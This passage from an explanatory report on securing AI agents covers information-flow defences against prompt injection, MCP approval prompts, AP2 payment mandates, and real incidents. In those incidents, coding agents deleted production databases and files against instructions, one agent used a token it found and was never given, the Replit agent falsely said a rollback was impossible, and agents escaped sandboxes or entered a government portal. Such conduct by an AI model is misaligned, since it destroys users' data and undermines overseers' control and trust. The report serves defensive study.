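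Another approach is to write a plan with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

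However, more branches give an attacker more to exploit. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to a malicious site while the agent still follows its plan. Policies help little because every action is a click, and whether a click is safe depends on what is on the screen.

### Who decides what is trusted

People have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that people who get too many approval requests will stop reading them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is wary of any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

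Developers can do much of this work in advance. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three general policies built from two rules. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who already have permission to read it.

The labels are harder to get right. In their test, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, so it may trust data that carries an attack, or distrust so much data that the agent can't do its work.

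*SPA* (2026), another design that plans first, shows the second problem. Turning on its data checks reduced successful attacks from four to none in 949 runs, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent. Most of the blocked plans used untrusted output as an argument for a more sensitive tool, as Dana's plan did with Bob's address.

Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft argue that such comparisons are unfair because an unprotected agent that completes more tasks would, in practice, ask a person to approve every important action. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3 percent of tasks, FIDES finished 50.1 percent, and their own agent, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1 percent.

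PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES that tells the model which policies apply so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, Dana can approve the email instead of each action. This fairly answers the complaint about lost tasks, but the researchers assumed that people would approve the right actions and stop the malicious ones. If a user vouches for a malicious email, everything that follows loses the protection.

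Other designs from 2026 try to block less:

- *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs really influenced a result and drops the labels of the rest. Under a policy like those of FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through. It did lose the label in a few attack cases, so an estimate of this kind gives a weaker guarantee than keeping every label.
- *APPA* (2026) helps the agent find another way after a block. In one test under attack, it completed 69.2 to 76.7 percent of tasks safely, depending on the model, against 35.8 to 45.0 percent for one setup of FIDES. That setup had no policies for several of the test's rules, such as those on exact recipients, so the comparison favors APPA.
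- CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer", which CaMeL's checks on single calls can't easily express. It caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote to test such rules, while a simplified CaMeL caught one.

### False information in a permitted action

An attacker can do harm without adding an action or changing the recipient. If Dana asks for a summary of her email, a planted message could make the quarantined model leave out a complaint or return an empty summary. The agent follows its plan and sends nothing to a stranger, but Dana gets a false summary. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could require every argument to be trusted. That would also block honest summaries of other people's messages.

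Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, that can declare some data trusted when it writes its plan, before it reads any outside data. This let it complete 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies enabled. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

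RANDORI blocked this attack when it couldn't declare the file trusted, but it also couldn't pay a real bill this way. A record of where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a false one in the same file. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL had trouble with the same task, and its designers don't consider this a case CaMeL is meant to prevent. The shop could compare the bill with a purchase order or ask the supplier to confirm it, but both checks require a source that the attacker can't edit.

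### Where the record can fail

The guarantee depends on an interpreter that never loses a label. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter lost them. For example, inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make it count as trusted. The interpreter could also miss information that leaked through a choice between two branches. They then built an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that untrusted data can't bypass the labels unless the plan explicitly declares it trusted. The proofs assume that developers label each source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

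CaMeL and FIDES also trust the tool descriptions, which the main model reads before it plans, so they don't protect against a poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration. A host would have to vet its servers first.

Labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator put the database result into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as if a user had written it, including text an attacker had planted in the database. The messaging agent then sent job applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own plan.

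Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. In their larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and never with the fix. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

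## Approval prompts and signed payment mandates

If Dana wants a replacement kettle but her agent chooses a refund, the shop's server can't detect the mistake from the call. To check what she wants, the server can prompt her about the call or require proof of limits she approved earlier.

### Asking in the middle of a call

The July 2026 revision of MCP changed how servers ask. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the shop's server can answer the call with a question instead of a refund:

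```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_refund": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund $40.00 for one kettle (order A-1182) to the customer's card?",
        "requestedSchema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(protected data)"
}
```

The client shows Dana the message, and she can accept, decline or close the dialog. The client then resends the original call with her answer attached. If she declines, the server might offer to send a replacement. If she closes the dialog, she has made no choice, so the server shouldn't treat that as consent.

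The first call has already ended by the time Dana answers. The server puts the state it needs in `requestState`, which the client returns unchanged, so any copy of the server can finish the job. Before July, the original call had to stay open while the user answered, as Körbächer explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). Supabase, a company that hosts databases, runs its MCP server without stored state, so it couldn't easily ask users questions that way. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Supabase gives two uses for the new method, which are confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

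`requestState` passes through the client, so a malicious client could alter it. If it affects what the server will allow, the server must be able to detect any change. `requestState` should also include the user's identity, a short expiry and a hash of the call's main arguments. Otherwise Dana's approval of a $40 refund might also work for a $400 one. These measures don't stop a client from sending the same approval twice, so the server has to keep its own record of the refunds it has paid.

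### What the person needs to see

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review a form before sending it. The server's developer writes the question. Dana would learn almost nothing from "Proceed with issue_refund?", but a client could display that question and still follow all of these rules.

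Clients can also ask for approval before sending a call, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that they show the tool's inputs when they ask. Dana would see an order number and the figure 40. The server can write a better question because it can look up the order and name the kettle. The independent project MCP4H applies a similar idea to file edits. A single changed line can be hard to judge without the lines around it, so its file server shows the user a before-and-after comparison.

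The server should build the approval question from its own records, because text that misled the model could also distort a summary the model wrote. The important details have to be visible too, which they weren't in the WhatsApp demonstration.

Even when the question is clear, the server has only indirect evidence of Dana's answer, because it arrives through the client. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a developer using MCP's official Ruby kit registers a function that answers these questions, and the kit then resends the call automatically. The function is supposed to ask Dana, but the server couldn't tell if it always returned "accept" instead. Some clients can't ask questions, and a server isn't allowed to send them to a client that hasn't declared support for them. In that case, the safe response to a large refund request is to refuse it.

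For stronger evidence, the server can send Dana to a web page outside the client. The client must show her the full address and get her consent before opening the page, and must not be able to see what she enters there. The server must verify that the person on the page is the user whose client made the call. MCP requires this method for passwords, API keys and payment credentials. It is slower than clicking a button in a dialog, so it is poorly suited to approving every $40 refund.

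### Why frequent prompts lose force

People who get many approval prompts stop reading them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to attacks in which someone floods a user's phone with login requests until the user blindly approves one. If an agent asks too often, its users also start approving blindly, and their approvals are then weak evidence of what they wanted.

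The best published figures on how often users approve permission prompts come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

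Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

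Testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how careful people normally are. Some of the decline could also come from testers who clicked quickly and reached 50 prompts sooner. Even if real developers do somewhat better, approval is weak evidence of intent when the check misses more than four in five obvious dangers.

Many users also avoid prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

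Anthropic responded by letting software review most actions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used auto mode by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or contrary to the user's request. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands from the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that it allowed.

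Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The classifier missed 11 percent of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one larger decision than to dozens of small ones. With a signed mandate, the person also makes one larger decision by approving limits for the agent to act within.

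### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It developed it with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to the tracker page *What is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)?*. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for logging in. PPC Land reports that the alliance formed two working groups, one on how agents authenticate and one on payments. The current version, 0.2, added support for purchases made while the buyer is away, according to the FIDO Alliance.

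Few people have used AP2 so far. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that tracks such standards, listed early pilots but no verified production deployment by an outside company.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a possible attacker. Ordinary software has to make all the checks and run the "trusted surface", the screen where the buyer reads and approves a mandate.

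A mandate is a signed record of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, while a closed one authorizes a specific purchase:

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The buyer, through the trusted surface | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | The shop |
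| Open payment | The buyer, through the trusted surface | Limits such as the amount, the payee and the card | The credential provider, the payment network if there is one, and the shop's payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | One final order, as signed by the shop | The shop |
| Closed payment | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The exact amount, payee and card for that order | The same companies as for an open payment mandate |

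The credential provider, which may be a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. CaMeL's interpreter also checks actions against policies, but it runs on the agent's side. In AP2, the companies that receive the order and the money do the checking.

### Running shoes for at most $120

Suppose Dana tells her agent, "Buy me running shoes in women's size 9, for at most $120, by Friday." The agent finds two suitable models at an invented shop, Strider, and drafts an open checkout mandate. This is a simplified version:

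```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "strider", "name": "Strider" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "shoes",
        "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "road-w9", "title": "Road shoe, women's 9" },
          { "id": "tempo-w9", "title": "Tempo shoe, women's 9" }
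        ]
      }]
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1797033599
}
```

The last number is the expiry time, the end of Friday, December 11, 2026. The version of AP2 that Dana's agent uses has no separate limit for size, so the agent lists the product IDs of shoes in her size. Her spending limit goes in the open payment mandate:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 12000 }
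  ],
  "exp": 1797033599
}
```

The maximum is in cents. The full mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them. The payment mandate links to the checkout mandate.

The purchase then takes these steps:

1. The trusted surface shows Dana both mandates, confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs them. She can then leave.
2. The agent fills a basket, and Strider returns a signed checkout with the items and the total price.
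3. The agent signs two closed mandates, each with a hash of that checkout.
4. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with Dana's limits. If it complies, the provider releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. Strider compares the order with the checkout mandates and asks for payment. Its payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this order.
6. Strider and the processor return signed receipts.

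Here are three purchases the agent might attempt:

| Purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Road shoe, women's 9, $112 including shipping, on Tuesday | Passes | The product, shop, price and date are all within the limits |
| Road shoe, women's 9, $118 plus $9 shipping, on Wednesday | Fails | The credential provider sees a payment of $127 |
| Tempo shoe, women's 9, $95, no returns, delivery in three weeks, on Thursday | Passes | The mandates don't limit returns or delivery |

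Dana would have objected to the third purchase. She wanted the shoes to arrive by Friday because she had a race on Sunday. The agent treated Friday as the deadline for buying them, and she didn't notice the difference when she approved a mandate that expired that day.

### What the signature proves

The signature on Dana's mandate is evidence that she approved the mandate's limits, but it can't show that they captured what she wanted, especially since the agent wrote them. AP2's documentation therefore claims too much when it describes its mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent".

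The agent can also make a mistake that Dana cannot see. AP2 compares an order with the list of acceptable items using only the product IDs. If the agent put the ID of a size 8 next to the title of a size 9, Dana would see a size 9 but Strider would accept an order for a size 8. The trusted surface could prevent this by looking up each ID with the shop.

More detailed limits would help with the third purchase. AP2 lets developers define new ones, such as a latest delivery date. A company that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed, so the shop can't ignore Dana's deadline. It can instead ask her to approve the final order. This is the safe choice, but until shops support the new limit, it brings back the interruption the mandate was meant to avoid.

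Dana might have noticed the delivery date if she had been present for the final order. AP2 also supports purchases with the user present, and according to its documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose. An open mandate is most useful when she can't be present, for example when the agent is waiting for a price to fall.

The limits reduce what an attacker can achieve. Text planted in a product review could make the agent choose the worse of the two shoes, but not a television or a $500 pair. The limit of one pair is less secure. AP2 forbids the agent from using the same open mandate for a second order unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they don't, Dana's protection against paying for two pairs depends on the software that guards the agent's signing key.

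AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign the open mandates with its own key instead of the buyer's, after its trusted surface has obtained the buyer's consent. This is simpler because Dana doesn't need a digital credential. But Strider then has only the company's assurance that she approved, and the company must make sure that its model can't use the key without her consent.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what Dana approved, what Strider offered and what the agent accepted. That is far more than a payment log normally contains. Under AP2, the payment networks decide who bears the cost of the late shoes.

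### How the card networks' schemes differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on identifying the agent. According to the payments company Eco, it signs the agent's identity into the headers of the agent's web requests, whereas AP2 doesn't attest who the agent is. A shop could use both protocols. With Visa's signature alone, Strider could recognize Dana's agent but couldn't check which shoes she chose.

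Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer.

EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is planning a framework that would give shops, card issuers and networks a way to access details of what a buyer has authorized an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange these details now, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Without them, a bank reviewing Dana's complaint might see a valid $95 payment but not the limits she had approved.

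## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was trying to fix a problem in a test environment. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and no attacker or planted text was involved.

### One request, nine seconds

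The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

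The agent needed a Railway token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The deleted volume held the production database and Railway's backups of it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model writes this kind of explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what led to the call. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Crane says this ban was in both Cursor's general rules and PocketOS's own project rules.

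PocketOS restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

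Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on April 27. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restoration took about an hour because Railway had separate "disaster backups" on other storage. Most of the wait therefore came before the restoration began.

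### Whose token it was

Later retellings changed some of the facts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key and went looking for the backups after deleting the database. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor only used Anthropic's model. Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was how much time had passed when Crane wrote his account, and by then his customers were working again with the old data.

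Crane and Railway agree that the token was a Railway token belonging to PocketOS. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of his company's services. Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found it on the customer's machine. The agent did not search for the backups, because a single request deleted them along with the data.

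The two accounts differ on whether Crane could have made a safer token. He writes that Railway had no way to limit one and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

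Narrower tokens existed, as Railway says, but they might not have prevented the deletion. They work in fewer places, whereas Crane needed to restrict the actions a token allowed. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so even a token for a single environment would probably have had to cover production. The only option on Abdelwahab's list with finer permissions is a login method for outside applications.

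Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps disaster backups offsite whether or not customers set up their own. Both accounts can be true, but Crane could not reach either set of backups that weekend.

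Crane also had little reason to expect that the data could be recovered. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API call on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. When Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", although the API had worked as documented.

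### Controls that don't depend on the model

The data was lost only because the agent could read the token, the token permitted deletion, Railway deleted the volume immediately, and the backups were deleted with it. The written rules against destructive commands could not block the deletion, because they were only text for the model to follow. Human approval can also fail, because people may approve dangerous commands without reading them, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code showed. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. Crane cites an earlier case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team called this a critical bug.

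Railway could have prevented the loss or made it reversible at each of the four points, without knowing that the caller was an agent.

Making tokens expire soon after use helps prevent an agent from using one it finds later. Railway's own MCP server already works this way, according to Abdelwahab. The user logs in through the browser and chooses which projects the client may reach, then the client gets short-lived tokens and nothing is left on disk. If Crane's domain token had expired after he finished with the domains, Railway would have rejected the agent's request. But short-lived tokens don't stop an agent that can run commands on a developer's machine from running programs that are already logged in. Railway's command-line tool, for example, could serve the same purpose as the token.

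If the token had been limited to domain changes, Railway would have rejected the deletion request, no matter how the agent had obtained the token or what it believed about the volume. Applying least privilege to operations in this way would have prevented the harm without anyone having to notice a mistake. It works only if developers choose the narrow token, so the hosting company should make that the default and require a deliberate choice before issuing a broader one.

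The third control is a delay. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API erased them immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that standard, because an agent can type a name too. Confirmation by text message to the owner would meet it, as would confirmation by email if the agent can't access the mailbox.

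Companies run scripts that create and delete volumes automatically, and a required confirmation would leave those scripts waiting for a person. A delay lets the scripts run as before, but someone has to notice a mistake in time. If a volume is deleted on a Friday evening, the 48-hour delay could end before anyone returns to work. Crane noticed almost at once because his service failed.

A service can also appear to work while its data is still scheduled for deletion. In egartei5's *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, a Railway customer had accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and reattached the old volume. The website was back online, but Railway was still going to erase the volume on August 12. The customer had to cancel the deletion before then, using a link Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrator.

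Finally, backups need to be stored where the same credential can't reach them. Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups as well, which gives the owner time to respond but doesn't separate the backups from the volume. The offsite copies saved PocketOS because Crane's token couldn't delete them.

Tom's Hardware describes a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, a website owned by Alexey Grigorev. He had used Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" operation on a description that included the live site, deleting a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support team helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev has since added protection against deletion and a regular test that his backups can be restored, which can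 reveal a missing or months-old backup before he needs it.

### Agents that use credentials they weren't given

PocketOS had never given its agent the domain token for the staging task. Archit Lohokare, who runs the identity security company AppViewX, told Smith about an agent that did something similar. Somebody had asked it to create a sample database for testing. It found an SSH key, logged in to another server, and copied real personal data into a database the whole team could see. Lohokare sells a product meant to prevent this, and he didn't name the company involved.

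An agent can also reach beyond its task by breaking out of a sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was less likely to do this in controlled tests. But a model that seldom escapes might still use a token like Crane's, because the agent at PocketOS found the token in a file it could open without breaking out of anything.

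The result is probably also evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to all users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards target harmful requests from users, not an agent that uses a convenient key during ordinary work.

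Anthropic has also disclosed that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

MCP lets a server label its tools so that a client can decide when to ask the user for approval. A tool that deletes volumes might carry these labels:

```json
"annotations": {
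  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true
}
```

According to these labels, the tool changes something, the change may destroy data, and repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. If a server leaves the labels out, the client should assume by default that the tool can destroy data and isn't safe to repeat. A client could use the labels to run read-only tools automatically and ask the user before running the others.

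As their names indicate, these labels are only hints. The server's developer writes both the labels and the tool description, and the protocol doesn't check the labels against the code. The developer of a malicious server could mark a deletion tool as read-only so that the client never asks about it. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

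Even honest developers can't always give a tool a useful label, because one label covers the whole tool while the damage depends on the particular call. A tool named `run_query` might read one row of a database or delete a whole table. The only safe label for it is "destructive", but a client that follows that label will interrupt the user for every harmless lookup.

Labels would have made no difference at PocketOS, because the agent deleted the volume by sending a request from the command line directly to Railway's API, without using an MCP tool. Abdelwahab argues that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server, because the server offers only tools that Railway has defined in advance. This claim is too strong, because although a fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do through the server, the agent can still pick the wrong tool or reach the API another way. Railway has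 to enforce its limits in the API itself, since all of these requests go through it.

### Deleting the test orders

Servers can also make a destructive operation safer by changing how it works. Suppose Dana's shop placed some test orders before it opened. Dana asks her agent to delete them, and the agent sends the shop's tool server a request to delete the 30 oldest orders.

The server can start with a dry run, which works out what a call would do without doing it:

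```json
{
  "dry_run": true,
  "would_delete": 30,
  "paid_by_customers": 2,
  "operation_id": "del_52c8"
}
```

Dana sees that two customers ordered before the official opening and tells the agent to leave their orders out of the deletion. The server makes a new list of 28 orders and stores it under a new operation ID. The agent sends that ID to carry out the deletion.

If the server deletes the 28 orders but the network drops its reply, the client sends the call again. The call contains an operation ID, which the server matches to the finished job, so it returns the first result again. This makes the call idempotent, or safe to repeat. A repeated call containing only the instruction "delete the 28 oldest orders" would delete 28 more, all of them real.

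With delayed deletion, the server hides the 28 orders immediately but erases them only after 48 hours. The next morning, a colleague asks about a missing order, and Dana restores it. The dry run hadn't counted it as paid because the customer had placed it by phone and was going to pay on delivery.

Making the deletion call safe to repeat wouldn't have helped PocketOS, since a single deletion did all the damage. A dry run might have helped if it had reported that the volume belonged to production and was in use. Railway's dashboard has a similar feature for people, which collects changes for review before applying them. But an agent allowed to make both the dry run and the real call can misread the dry run's result and proceed anyway. Delayed deletion would have protected the data even if the agent misread the warning, provided that the same token couldn't also be used to end the delay early.

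### Replit's code freeze and the 48,000 files

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database that belonged to the investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Replit's agent already had access to the database, so it didn't need to find a stray token. The freeze evidently didn't remove that access, so it was only another instruction to the model. If the database had refused all changes during the freeze, the deletion would have failed. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, which HackerNoon says was untrue.

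In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which cites a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The developer had told it to repair and test copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last required the agent to clear out and rebuild a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them to the originals. The agent was supposed to delete about 7,300 of the 48,218 files.

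This agent accessed the files directly rather than through a tool server, so only the operating system could have blocked the deletion. Running the agent under an account that could read the original files but not change them would have protected them. The agent also destroyed the earlier versions of the files, which were stored in the project's Git repository on the same computer. After a similar loss with OpenAI's Codex, a user asked in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* for a strict boundary around the project folder, dry runs before large deletions, and an agent that moves files to the Recycle Bin by default.

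## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. The Australian government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI almost three months later, whereas Jer Crane at PocketOS noticed his agent's mistake almost at once.

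### What the agent reached

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that offers Medicare statistics to the public.

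OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information. It describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, but *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) says the portal contained private information. The non-public files were apparently internal to the website.

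Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that Albanese said the agent had written files to a server, while OpenAI's first public account didn't mention this. But OpenAI had disclosed the test file in its email to Services Australia two weeks earlier.

Other sites were involved besides the portal. Stanciuc (2026) reported four agencies in late September in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. By October 10, OpenAI had given notice of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

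### Why the government heard only in September

Most of these dates come from Information Age's report on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The entries for September 22 and the call to the signals agency come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

| Australian date | What happened |
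|---|---|
| June 19, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check |
| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which works on national cybersecurity |
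| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | Albanese announces the incident |

OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs. It had started the review after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then waited almost a month before telling the agencies because it wanted to finish investigating and give them a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

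The public inbox added a day and a half to the delay, and the government's procedures added several more days. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify this new kind of incident.

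The review recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time. The government accepted this recommendation in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the acceptance creates no reporting rule and sets no start date. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has said the company would support such a rule, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the intrusion could have brought the report forward by up to four weeks, but would not have shortened the eight weeks before the discovery.

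### The October 2026 practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), addresses incidents like this. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and it calls such systems "super intelligence".

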